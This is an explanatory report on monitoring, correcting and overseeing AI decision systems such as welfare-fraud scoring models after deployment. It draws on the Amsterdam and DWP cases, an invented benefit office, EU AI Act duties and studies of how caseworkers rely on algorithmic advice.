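# Monitoring, correcting and changing AI decision systems after deployment

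## How an AI decision system works before and after deployment

An AI decision system is software that produces a score, ranking, recommendation or decision about a case, together with the rules and people that turn that output into action. Welfare offices use such systems to pick claims for investigation, banks to grade loan applicants, and hospitals to support diagnosis. After launch, staff have to interpret the system's outputs, find its errors, trace each error to a cause and change the system without breaking something else. How well they can do this depends heavily on what the developers decided, measured and wrote down before launch. Staff often learn from real cases that some of those decisions were wrong.

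In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König describe the technical core of these systems as assigning a single number to a person or thing. That number then informs a decision, with or without a human involved. Systems that use machine learning have two algorithms. A learning algorithm goes through past cases with known results and builds a statistical model of the features that tend to accompany each result. A scoring algorithm, usually much simpler, applies that model to a new case. In older "expert systems", people wrote the scoring rules by hand.

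### Model, decision rule and human procedure

The model produces a score, which has no effect until somebody acts on it. A decision rule turns the score into an instruction, such as "investigate every claim that scores above 0.7", where 0.7 is the threshold. A human procedure then determines who looks at the case, what they see and what they may decide.

The city of Amsterdam built Smart Check to screen welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by an investigative newsroom, explains that the model calculated a risk score from 15 features of an application and that every application scoring above 0.56 went to investigation. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, *Researchworthiness*, one enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved investigation, a colleague investigated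 it, and an employee of another department made the final decision.

Each of these parts can fail while the others work. When Amsterdam tried Smart Check on live applications in 2023, it flagged too many people, and it wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. Lighthouse Reports tentatively attributed the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. The bias was harder to fix because it probably came from the scores themselves. The human procedure was also faulty. The city had measured its caseworkers' errors, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the caseworkers also wrongly picked out women and Dutch nationals more often. An organisation that responds to every fault by retraining the model will not fix a bad threshold or a bad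 interview routine.

Organizations can also use similar models with quite different human procedures. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record from the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, describes a model that estimates the probability that a request for a benefit advance is fraudulent. The department sends high-risk requests to an employee without disclosing the risk rating or that a model made the referral. It also mixes in a control group of randomly chosen requests, so the employee cannot infer much from receiving one. Amsterdam instead showed staff which data had led to a flag and trained them not to trust the model too much.

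### Two phases and two roles

The development phase is the period in which an organisation specifies, builds, tests and approves a system. The application phase, also called deployment, begins when the system handles real cases. The boundary can look unclear because many systems start with a pilot. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards agency NIST, place it at the point where a system enters "at least partial working operation". By that definition, a pilot with real claimants belongs to the application phase, whatever its organisers call it. Amsterdam was still developing Smart Check when it first ran the system on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts re-examine the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The application phase began with the 2023 pilot, which could lead to an investigation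 of somebody's bank statements.

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes providers from deployers. In the definitions that the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur reproduces, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The distinction carries legal duties and also affects who can correct a system. Amsterdam and DWP built their own systems and so held both roles. An office that buys its system learns from its own investigations which flags were wrong, but usually only the provider can alter the model. The office then has to report errors to the provider, and in the meantime it may be able to change only its threshold and its own procedures.

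### A worked example: the benefit office

The running example is an invented benefit office that screens 100,000 claims a year, 2,000 of which involve an overpayment. Its model flags 5,000 claims for investigation, and 1,200 of those turn out to be overpaid. The model therefore misses 800 overpayments and flags 3,800 claims that involve none.

| | Overpaid | Correct | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
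| Flagged | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 94,200 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that were overpaid, here 1,200 / 5,000 = 24%. Recall is the share of overpaid claims that the system caught, here 1,200 / 2,000 = 60%. The 3,800 wrong flags are false positives, and they affect 3,800 / 98,000 = 3.9% of the people whose claims were correct. The 800 overpaid claims that the system missed are false negatives. They are among the 95,000 unflagged claims, which nobody had a reason to check.

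Raising precision usually lowers recall. If the office raises its threshold, it will investigate fewer innocent people but miss more overpayments. The UK data protection regulator similarly notes in ICO's *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information* that tuning a system for precision tends to reduce false positives, while tuning it for recall tends to reduce false negatives. Overall accuracy is nearly useless here because a system that never flagged anyone would classify 98% of claims correctly, compared with 95.4% for the office's system.

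The 2% overpayment rate in the example is plausible. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts DWP's overpayments at 3.2% of benefit spending in 2025–26, though that figure counts money instead of claims and includes officials' mistakes. The example's model is probably too good to be realistic. A claim it flags is twelve times as likely to be overpaid as a claim picked at random (24% against 2%), whereas DWP reports that its own model is about three times as effective at finding fraud risk as a random control group.

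In a real office, the table's figure of 800 missed overpayments would be hard to obtain. Investigators would discover the 3,800 wrong flags in the course of their work, but they would learn of the missed overpayments only by checking a sample of unflagged claims. DWP's national overpayment figure also comes from statistical sampling.

### Why a test before release cannot settle the matter

Smart Check did well in testing. The first version had been nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and the developers removed most of that gap by giving some training cases more weight and others less. Internal tests also showed a 20% improvement in accuracy, according to the Pulitzer Center account. According to the public register entry, the model judged applications better than a member of staff could. In a pilot on nearly 1,600 live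 applications, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, was no better at finding the applications that warranted scrutiny, and was biased in the opposite direction. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023.

Lighthouse Reports found the decline hard to attribute, but one likely contributor is that more than half of the cases in Smart Check's training data were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of the real population. Suppose the benefit office tests its model on 10,000 old investigation files, half of which involve overpaid claims. If the model still catches 60% of overpaid claims and wrongly flags 3.9% of correct ones, it will flag 3,000 overpaid claims and about 194 correct ones, for a precision of 94%. In use, the same model with the same threshold has a precision of 24%. The difference arises without any mistake in the test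 or deterioration in the model, because overpaid claims are much rarer among ordinary claims than among files that somebody had already found suspicious.

A careful developer can correct for that difference. Other differences are harder to correct in advance because they arise only once the system is running. Investigators may work differently when a flag affects a real person's income, claimants may change how they fill in the form, and the law or the labour market may shift. Such changes in the cases, or in what they imply, are called drift. Rao and colleagues argue that controlled tests cannot account for these real-world dynamics. They write mainly about generative AI, where the same input can also produce different outputs, but they consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning too. Marabelli, Newell and Handunge (2021), in *The lifecycle of algorithmic decision-making systems*,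 add that organisations often cannot test thoroughly before deployment and that competition pushes them to release early.

The earlier test is still necessary. Testing on past applications exposed Smart Check's original bias before it had harmed anyone. A test also gives staff a baseline measure of performance, which they can use later to judge whether the system has become worse. Amsterdam went further than most and also measured the performance of its human caseworkers, so it could tell whether the model improved on them.

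### The corrective loop

Some errors will appear only when the system is in use, so an organisation needs a routine for changing the system in response. Suppose investigators at the benefit office notice that many of the 3,800 wrong flags concern people whose employers pay them every four weeks. These people receive thirteen wage payments a year, so two fall in the same calendar month, and the model treats the doubled income as a sign of undeclared earnings. The corrective loop would then run as follows.

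1. Record: for every claim, the office keeps the inputs, the score, the model version, the threshold in force and what staff did.
2. Interpret: an investigator treats the flag as a reason to look, reads the payslips and notes what explains the income.
3. Compare with the outcome: the office sets each flag against what the investigation established and counts the wrong flags by type of claim.
4. Diagnose: analysts find the pay-cycle pattern and trace it to the way the model calculates monthly income. The threshold and the interview procedure are sound.
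5. Change: the developers average income over a longer period.
6. Retest: they run the old and new versions on the same past claims, and check that wrong flags fall while the new version still catches the overpayments that the old one caught.
7. Release: a named person approves the new version, and the office keeps the old one ready for a rollback, meaning a return to it if the new version misbehaves.

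Recording then starts again, because the new version will have errors of its own.

DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compared a year of the model's referrals with the decisions that employees then made. For some age groups, the model referred people more often than the comparison group, yet those referrals proved right less often. It also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although employees rejected the referred requests at an equivalent rate. DWP concluded that it would retrain the model and repeat the analysis afterwards. This process includes comparison, change and a planned retest, but little diagnosis. The main text gives no cause for the mismatch, only the expectation that retraining will bring the model closer to actual fraud risks. Retraining may well work, but if the cause lies in the record of past decisions, using more of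 the same record could carry the fault into the new version.

In the worst case, the loop reinforces an error by recording it in the data as correct. If the benefit office investigates only flagged claims and treats the rest as correct, the 800 overpayments it missed enter the next training set as examples of honest claims.

### Reviewing the whole process

*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) proposes that oversight should cover this entire sequence, not just the model. It takes this idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public authorities. Courts that review such decisions mostly examine how the official reached them, not whether the outcome was right. They ask whether the official considered all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, avoided even the appearance of bias, and did not hand the decision over entirely to someone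 else. A court can examine most of this without knowing what the official was thinking, and the paper argues that a reviewer can likewise examine much of an automated decision without an explanation of the model's inner workings.

The reviewability framework divides the process into four stages. Commissioning covers defining the problem, assessing impact and procurement. Model building runs from data collection to testing. Decision-making includes deployment, daily use and the consequences of decisions, and investigation covers audit and disclosure. At each stage, the responsible people should set limits, keep suitable records, check compliance and revise the process where necessary. The framework is therefore cyclical. Marabelli and colleagues also call the lifecycle "circular", because problems in use reopen questions of design. Similarly, Algo.Rules' *Rules for the Design of Algorithmic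 Systems*, a German code of practice from 2019, requires operators who find a negative effect to identify its cause and adapt the system. It also advises against using any system too complex for people to oversee and change.

Reviewability is distinctive for its focus on records, especially its requirement that records of use capture what staff actually do, since daily practice tends to depart from manuals and workflow charts. Cobbe and colleagues oppose logging everything, because a mass of undigested logs can hide a problem as effectively as having no logs, and detailed files on benefit claimants are a privacy risk. They ask for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate to the need and comprehensible to the people who will read them. They also concede that transparency achieves little unless somebody has the power to act on what it reveals.

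For one of the benefit office's 3,800 wrongly flagged claimants, a reviewer working this way would want the office's written definition of "overpaid", the source of the training cases, the test results that justified the threshold, the score and inputs for this claim, the investigator's notes, and any earlier audit that had found the same fault. A missing record is also a finding, because it means the office could not trace an error at that stage of the process.

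## What must be settled during development

Much of what a reviewer would ask for has to exist before the first real claim arrives. A year later, an office can work out its model's original error rate only if someone kept the old model and test cases, and it can't recover log entries the system never wrote. Before release, the people responsible need to settle what the system is for, how well it performs overall and for particular groups, and how much error they will accept. They also need to decide what the system will log, who can stop it, how to monitor it and what to fall back on if it fails.

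The EU's AI Act requires most of these items for systems it classes as high-risk, but it is vague on several points where a benefit office would need a definite answer.

### When the duties apply

The Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, including decisions on public benefits and credit. The second is AI that forms part of products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The main duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were running late.

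Systems already in use before those dates are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A benefit office that launched its model this year could therefore run it unchanged until 2030 without meeting the requirements below. These delays also mean there is no enforcement record yet by which to judge the requirements.

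### Purpose, risks and acceptable error

*Article 9*, in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, sets out a risk management process that runs for the system's whole life. Providers identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose. They estimate how serious those risks are, including under foreseeable misuse, and adopt measures against them. They should remove risks through design where they can, control the rest, and give deployers the information and, where appropriate, the training to handle them.

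All of this depends on the stated purpose. "Detect fraud" would be too vague for the benefit office. "Select claims for an interview about a possible overpayment" is better, because it excludes using the score to suspend somebody's payments. The office must also decide whether to count overpayments caused by its own clerks. If it does not, some of the 1,200 flags in the example that looked right become wrong, and precision falls although the model is the same.

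Article 9 also requires providers to judge that the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have already defined. These thresholds limit how often the system may err and are separate from the score of 0.7 at which the office investigates. The Act doesn't specify numbers, so each provider must choose its own.

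These limits are hard to choose because each one affects the other measures. Suppose the office decides that the system may flag at most 5% of correct claims. With 98,000 correct claims, it could wrongly flag 4,900 people. If it also catches 1,200 overpayments, the office will conduct 6,100 investigations, about four out of five of them into people who did nothing wrong. The office should work out these effects before anybody signs off on a limit. It also needs a minimum for recall, since it could meet any limit on wrong flags by flagging almost nobody.

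The process covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, a limit that deployers could easily overlook. It would probably not cover a clumsy interview routine at the benefit office, so the office would have to find and fix that problem itself.

### Baselines for everyone and for subgroups

Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for biases and for gaps that would prevent compliance. The training and test data must also be relevant and "sufficiently representative", as quoted by the law firm activeMind.legal. Such an examination ought to catch a gap like the one in Amsterdam's training files, which contained far more suspicious cases than the real caseload.

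The European Commission's *Article 15* page requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and requires providers to declare that level and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use. The Commission's *Article 13* page requires the instructions to also cover the intended purpose, circumstances that could reduce accuracy, any changes the provider has planned in advance, maintenance needs and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs. For a deployer that bought its system, the declared accuracy is the baseline. Overall accuracy is nearly useless when overpayments are rare, so a deployer given only that figure has very little to compare against.

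Providers have to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate". This is a weakness because an overall figure can hide poor performance for one group. Suppose 4,000 of the office's 98,000 correct claims come from people whose employers pay them every four weeks, and the model wrongly flags 600 of them, or 15%. For everybody else the rate is 3,200 / 94,000 = 3.4%. The overall rate is still 3.9%, which is within the 5% limit.

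Small groups also give imprecise baselines. If the test file holds 200 correct claims from some group and the model flags 8 of them, the measured rate is 4%. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates compatible with that result, runs from about 2% to 8%, so a rate of 7% in use might be due to chance. With 2,000 claims and 80 wrong flags, the interval narrows to between 3.2% and 5.0%. The provider should supply the counts as well as the percentages, so that later analysts can tell which comparisons the baseline supports.

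Comparing groups by ethnic origin or health requires data that EU law tightly restricts. The European Parliament and Council added an Article 4a that lets providers of high-risk systems process such data for bias checks where this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. Deployers may do the same under similar conditions, but Article 4a does not oblige them to. Whoever holds the data may not pass it to others and must delete it after correcting the bias or at the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.

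Because these safeguards require the records to be deleted, the only baseline left for monitoring will be a table of counts, which nobody will be able to break down another way. Before deleting the records, the provider has to consider which breakdowns a future reviewer will want, such as ethnic origin within each age group.

### Documentation and logs

Article 11 requires providers to draw up technical documentation that demonstrates compliance and is clear enough for authorities and outside assessors to follow. The 2026 amendments let small and mid-sized companies use a simplified form.

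The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs should help people recognise risks and substantial modifications (changes that may need new approval), support the provider's monitoring, and let the deployer follow the system's operation. The Act lists minimum contents only for logs of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who verified the result.

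No such list exists for a benefit system. A practical guide from the AAI Institute recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and users' changes. That is a sensible start, but to reconstruct a decision, a reviewer would also need the model version and the threshold in force that day. The investigator's findings are usually kept in a separate case-management system. Unless the developers give both systems a shared reference number, the office will later have to match flags to outcomes by name and date.

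### The power to stop, and something to fall back on

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems that people can effectively oversee. Providers can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stop the whole system safely.

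A stop button is of little use to a manager who doesn't know what will happen after pressing it. The benefit office receives about 400 claims per working day and investigates 20 of them, finding roughly five overpayments. If it switched the model off and investigated 20 random claims a day, it would find one overpayment every two or three days. In a week without the model, the office would therefore miss about 22 overpayments that it would otherwise have caught. A manager who knows that figure in advance can weigh it against the harm from a faulty model. Without it, the manager will be tempted to wait for more evidence before switching the model off.

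The Act is weakest on storing earlier versions. Article 15 requires systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, but it lists backup and fail-safe plans only as measures providers "may" use. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions more generally. *What Article 15 actually asks for*, an article in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, proposes a written fallback specification that would state what replaces the system (human review, a previous model, simple rules or a refusal to answer), whom to notify and what accuracy to expect. It treats an untested fallback as a mere assumption.

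That goes beyond the Act's text, but doing less would be unwise. The stored version has to include the threshold and the code that prepares the inputs, because if the claim form has changed, an old model will fail or, worse, give plausible but wrong results. The first release has no earlier version, so its fallback is the manual routine, which works only while the office still employs people who know it.

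### Monitoring tests the same requirements again

The European Commission's *Article 72* connects development with use by requiring providers to actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow them to evaluate "continuous compliance" with Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act, which contains Articles 9 to 15. The provider must therefore keep checking whether the training data still resemble the incoming claims, the declared accuracy still holds and the logs still record what they should.

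As worded, this duty covers more than the error rate. If the only person trained to halt the benefit office's system left for another job while its accuracy stayed level, the system would have a compliance problem that monitoring accuracy would not detect.

Monitoring must follow a plan, which is part of the technical documentation, so an assessor can ask to see it. The Commission must issue guidance on the plan, including a template, by 2 September 2027. The template will be voluntary because the 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a harmonised one and gave providers more freedom to adapt the plan to their organisation. The template may arrive only three months before the Annex III duties begin, and a provider that waits for it before deciding what to log will probably have to rebuild part of a finished system.

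The postponement delayed the requirements that Article 72 monitoring checks, but not Article 72 itself. In practice, an Annex III provider has until December 2027 to get a monitoring plan working. A usable plan would state, for every measure, where the data come from, how often someone calculates it, which values are too high or too low, who receives the result and what that person must then do.

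### What deployer and provider owe each other

The provider of a purchased system rarely sees what happened to a case. Its monitoring depends on the deployer, whose duties the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. Deployers must:

- use the system according to its instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it;
- ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as they control them;
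- monitor operation on the basis of the instructions and, where relevant, inform the provider;
- keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months.

If a deployer has reason to think that even correct use may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authorities. Article 73, on providers' reports of serious incidents, applies to the deployer only if it cannot reach the provider. Deployers must also tell people if a system helps to make decisions about them in an Annex III area.

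Six months is short for benefit decisions. If the system flags a claim in January, the investigator reports in May and the claimant appeals in August, an office that deletes logs after six months will already have lost the score and the inputs. Article 26 requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", so the office could keep logs for the minimum period and still breach the Act. Data protection law, however, favours shorter retention. The developers should set the period by finding out how long investigations and appeals actually take.

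Under Article 72, the data "may be provided by deployers" or come from other sources, and Article 26 has deployers inform providers "where relevant". Neither article sets a format, schedule or minimum content for this exchange. By contrast, Article 25, as amended, requires a written agreement between a provider and its suppliers of models or components on the information, technical access and other assistance the suppliers must give, with an exception for most free and open-source components. Deployers and providers would benefit from including a similar agreement in their purchase contract.

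The contract could require the benefit office to send the provider a monthly file with one line per investigated claim, giving the reference number, score, model version, threshold, result of the investigation and any override with its reason. The file should include the same information for a random sample of unflagged claims, to reveal missed overpayments. The provider would have to give the office a diagnosis within a fixed time and tell it about faults that other customers had found. Privacy law can limit this sharing. Rao and colleagues, in their NIST report on monitoring, cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally share without consent. Before the system goes live, the parties need to find a lawful basis for sharing the data or agree to exchange counts instead of individual records.

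For an office that buys its system, the table below matches each development requirement to a check made while the system is in use. The Act leaves most of these checks to the provider's plan, so other arrangements are possible.

| Settled during development | Articles | Check in use | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated purpose | 9, 13 | Compare a sample of real uses with the purpose | Office manager stops other uses |
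| List of risks, limits on error | 9 | Reassess risks from monitoring data; compare error rates with limits | Provider's risk manager |
| Representative data | 10 | Compare incoming claims with the training and test data | Office reports changes; provider's developers correct the data |
| Overall and subgroup baselines | 13, 15 | Recalculate the same measures from investigation results | Office analyst reports; provider's analyst diagnoses |
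| Technical documentation | 11 | Compare the documents with the version in use | Provider's compliance officer |
| Logs | 12, 26 | Reconstruct a sample of past decisions | Office keeps logs; provider repairs gaps in logging |
| Power to override and stop | 14, 26 | Rehearse a stop; check cover for absences | Named official at the office |
| Fallback or earlier version | 15 (optional) | Run it on current claims | Provider restores it; office approves its use |
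| Monitoring plan | 72 | Compare planned checks with those carried out | Provider's monitoring lead |

### Sending findings back to the design stage

Information from deployment should also inform development. Under Article 9, risk management includes evaluating further risks using data from post-market monitoring. The reason, according to a recital to the Act (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), is that providers should be able to use experience to improve their systems and "the design and development process", or to take corrective action in time.

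In the case of the four-weekly wages, averaging income over a longer period repairs the model, but the provider's requirements were also faulty because nobody had listed pay cycles as a risk. The provider should enter the risk in its file, add four-weekly earners to the test cases, and calculate a baseline and set a limit for that group. It should also add a note about the weakness to the instructions for any customer still running the old version. Otherwise, the next redesign could bring the fault back and still pass every test.

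Article 9 is best read as requiring providers to act on risks discovered through monitoring, although its wording leaves some doubt. Providers must adopt measures against the risks "identified pursuant to point (a)", meaning those they could foresee, while risks that emerge from monitoring come under point (c). Read literally, this would let a provider evaluate a new risk and then do nothing. But the same article calls for reducing all risks identified under the whole paragraph, as far as technically feasible. It also describes the process as continuous and iterative, so a risk exposed by monitoring is a known risk by the next round and falls under point (a).

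### What practitioners say is missing

The Act assumes that providers know how to monitor. The NIST monitoring report of March 2026 gives reason to doubt it. Rao and colleagues started from 23 papers and drafted a set of monitoring categories, partly with suggestions from three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal experts, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a NIST consortium. (These add up to 216, although the report speaks of more than 250.) They extended the literature to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The result was six categories:

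- functionality: whether the system continues to work as intended;
- operations: whether it provides a consistent service across its infrastructure;
- human factors: how people and the system interact, including quality and transparency;
- security: where the system is open to attack or misuse;
- compliance: whether it adheres to laws, standards and directives;
- large-scale impacts: whether its wider effects promote "human flourishing".

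The main finding is that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are still "nascent". Workshop participants said that they lacked trusted standards and that it was often unclear what to monitor. They asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted agreement on which deviations from a baseline should trigger a review or correction. They had trouble with logs scattered across several systems, and asked who should monitor, who should repair, and who can act on monitoring results. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues read as a possible sign that researchers have neglected them.

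This is evidence about what practitioners find difficult. It does not show how common each problem is, and the project tested no monitoring method. Because the project focused on generative AI, it probably overstates the difficulty for a benefit office, where an investigator can usually find out whether a claim involved an overpayment. There is often no comparable way to check a chatbot's answer. The complaints about baselines, logs and responsibility still apply to a benefit office with little adjustment, and the developers could have settled those matters before release.

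### How much to fix in advance

Teams have good reason to set requirements early. A team that sees its pilot results first can persuade itself that whatever error rate it got is acceptable, and by then it has spent the money and announced the launch. Amsterdam had measured its caseworkers before the pilot, which made the pilot's disappointing result hard to explain away. Deciding early also preserves information that would otherwise be lost.

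However, some requirements cannot be known at the start. Nobody at the benefit office would have thought of pay cycles as a category for fairness testing. Drift also becomes visible only in use. Rao and colleagues report that monitoring depends heavily on the specific use, and cite a warning that standards written today may not suffice in a year. Participants in their workshops also raised Goodhart's law, by which a measure loses its value once people aim at it, and the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to get. Setting limits early can make both problems worse. For example, wrong flags are easy to count, so an office might set a limit only for those. It could then meet the limit by raising the threshold for flagging, without noticing that it was missing more overpayments.

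Logs, baselines, reference numbers, the fallback and the authority to stop should be firm before release, because they are hard or impossible to add afterwards and an early mistake in them does little harm. The office also needs a first version of the subgroup list and the numerical limits so that it can tell a disappointing result from an acceptable one, but it should expect to revise them after the first few months of real cases.

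If limits can be revised, the team can again persuade itself that poor results are acceptable, and Article 9 has no specific rule against loosening a limit that the system has just failed. A reasonable safeguard is to let the team tighten limits or add subgroups freely, but relax a limit only with written reasons and the approval of someone not responsible for the system's results. The office should keep reporting performance against the old limit for a year or so, to make a convenient change harder to hide.

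### Records and tests

Checklists are a common way to assess preparation. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, contains yes-or-no questions such as whether the documentation covers accuracy, error rates and limits. These questions catch complete omissions, but an office with a poor baseline could still answer yes to all of them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, similarly complains that teams point to an organisation chart as evidence of oversight, when the evidence should be a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for intervention, the escalation route and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

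A reviewer can learn more from a few practical tests:

- Compare dates. The purpose, metrics and error limits should carry earlier dates than the test results, and every later change should have a reason and a signature.
- Draw 20 closed claims at random, flagged and unflagged, including some close to the deletion date. Somebody outside the project should be able to reconstruct the inputs, score, model version, threshold and staff action for each.
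- Ask the person with the power to stop the system to do so in a rehearsal, without help from the developers, and then run a day's claims through the fallback.
- Pick an error that the office reported to its provider and follow it through the diagnosis to the risk file, the test cases and the instructions for use. If the office has reported no errors since launch, check whether investigators have a way to report one.

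## Interpreting outputs and overriding them

Once a system is live, staff encounter its errors one case at a time, while working through a queue. They decide what each output means, whether to act on it and what to record.

### Reading a score

Suppose an investigator at the benefit office opens a claim that the model scored at 0.74. The chance that the claim was overpaid is below 24%, although the score looks like a 74% chance. Only 24% of the claims above the 0.7 threshold turn out to be overpaid, and a claim this close to the threshold is less likely to be overpaid than the average flagged claim.

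As with the precision measured in tests, the gap could come from old investigation files in which half the claims were overpaid. If the scores are accurate for those files, a score of 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3 among them. Among ordinary claims the starting odds are 2 to 98 instead of 1 to 1, so the correct odds are 7/3 × 2/98, or about 0.048, which is a probability of 4.5%. Investigators shouldn't have to work this out themselves. The office can count past results by score and show the share beside each new flag, as in this invented breakdown:

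| Score | Flagged claims | Overpaid | Share overpaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 1,500 | 90 | 6% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 1,500 | 165 | 11% |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 2,000 | 945 | 47% |
| All flags | 5,000 | 1,200 | 24% |

The claim scored 0.74 therefore has about a one-in-seventeen chance of being overpaid. Even in the top band, a flag is grounds for reviewing a claim, not proof that it was overpaid.

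These shares are averages, and the figures for some groups are very different. Among four-weekly earners, the model wrongly flags 600 of 4,000 correct claims. If overpayments are as common in this group as elsewhere, there are about 80, and the model flags about 48 of them. A flag on a four-weekly earner would then be right about 7% of the time. An investigator who knows only the overall figure of 24% will be far too suspicious of these people.

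The investigator also has to know which outcome the score estimates. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied a child-protection tool that rates reported children from 1 to 20. The rating predicts whether the agency will remove the child from home within two years, because removal is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in the agency's own records. It does not estimate whether the current allegation is true or whether a visit would help. At the benefit office, a high score is not grounds for accusing anyone of fraud, because the office's own clerks may have caused the overpayment.

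Some claims fall outside the system's intended use. The claimant may receive a benefit that did not exist when the developers trained the model, or a field on the form may be blank. The investigator should then ignore the score, handle the claim manually and report the problem.

Investigators can add information that the model lacks, such as a payslip, a letter from an employer or a phone call. Rereading the fields that the model has already used adds much less. If the model flagged a claim because income doubled in March, seeing the doubled income on the screen doesn't confirm the flag, because it is the same evidence. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, found that caseworkers gave similar reasons for departing from scores. Caseworkers thought the algorithm overemphasised historical data and particular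 risk factors and lacked knowledge of the context. Those can be good reasons, but a caseworker could give them about any score, so the office needs to know what context was missing.

### Choosing which cases people review

The office could have somebody check every claim before paying it. At 400 claims a day and ten minutes each, this would take about nine full-time staff, who would have to find eight overpaid claims among 392 correct ones. People are bad at staying alert for errors that rare. Reviewing every case makes more sense when there are few cases and each matters a great deal, as in medical diagnosis.

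Reviewing only flagged claims reduces the load to 20 a day and leaves reviewers time to read the documents, but nobody checks the 800 overpayments that the model misses each year. Some organisations may prefer to send reviewers only the uncertain cases, such as those scoring between 0.6 and 0.8, and let the system settle the rest. This works only if the model's errors tend to fall among the uncertain cases. If a doubled monthly wage produces a score of 0.9, the system will settle the claims that most need human review.

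With later sampling, the office acts first and then checks a selection of closed cases. This is cheap, and it can reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single claim. But it comes too late for a claimant whose payments have already stopped, so it suits small decisions that the office can easily reverse.

An office can combine these designs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, in which somebody corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which developers or others study aggregate results and change the system. They add a compliance layer that enforces rules and contracts. The benefit office could sensibly review flags before opening investigations and sample everything else later.

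### Automation bias and its opposite

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. This bias can lead an investigator to ignore a suspicious document because the model did not flag the claim (an omission error), or to pursue a flag even though the payslip explains the income (a commission error). The opposite fault is under-reliance, or algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice they would have done better to follow.

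*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with evidence that people both follow wrong advice and reject correct advice. In it, 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about food-stamp rules. A control group of 31 worked alone and got 49% right. The other 94 saw chatbot suggestions, which the researchers had written in advance so that between 53% and 100% were correct. On the questions that sometimes came with a wrong suggestion, seeing one cut accuracy by 18 percentage points from the control group's 38%. Accuracy fell most on easy questions, from 75% to about 30%. Yet caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were at least 96% accurate, averaged only 76%, so they must have rejected a good deal of correct advice. Caseworkers' impressions of the chatbot's accuracy barely correlated with its real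 accuracy (0.04).

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone and then again after seeing an AI answer with citations. Over 736 decisions, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 mistakes and abandoned 23 correct answers. Physicians who started out wrong adopted correct advice 64.3% of the time, and those who started out right resisted incorrect advice 64.6% of the time. They resisted it 92% of the time when they thought no citation supported it, and 34.8% of the time when they thought at least one did.

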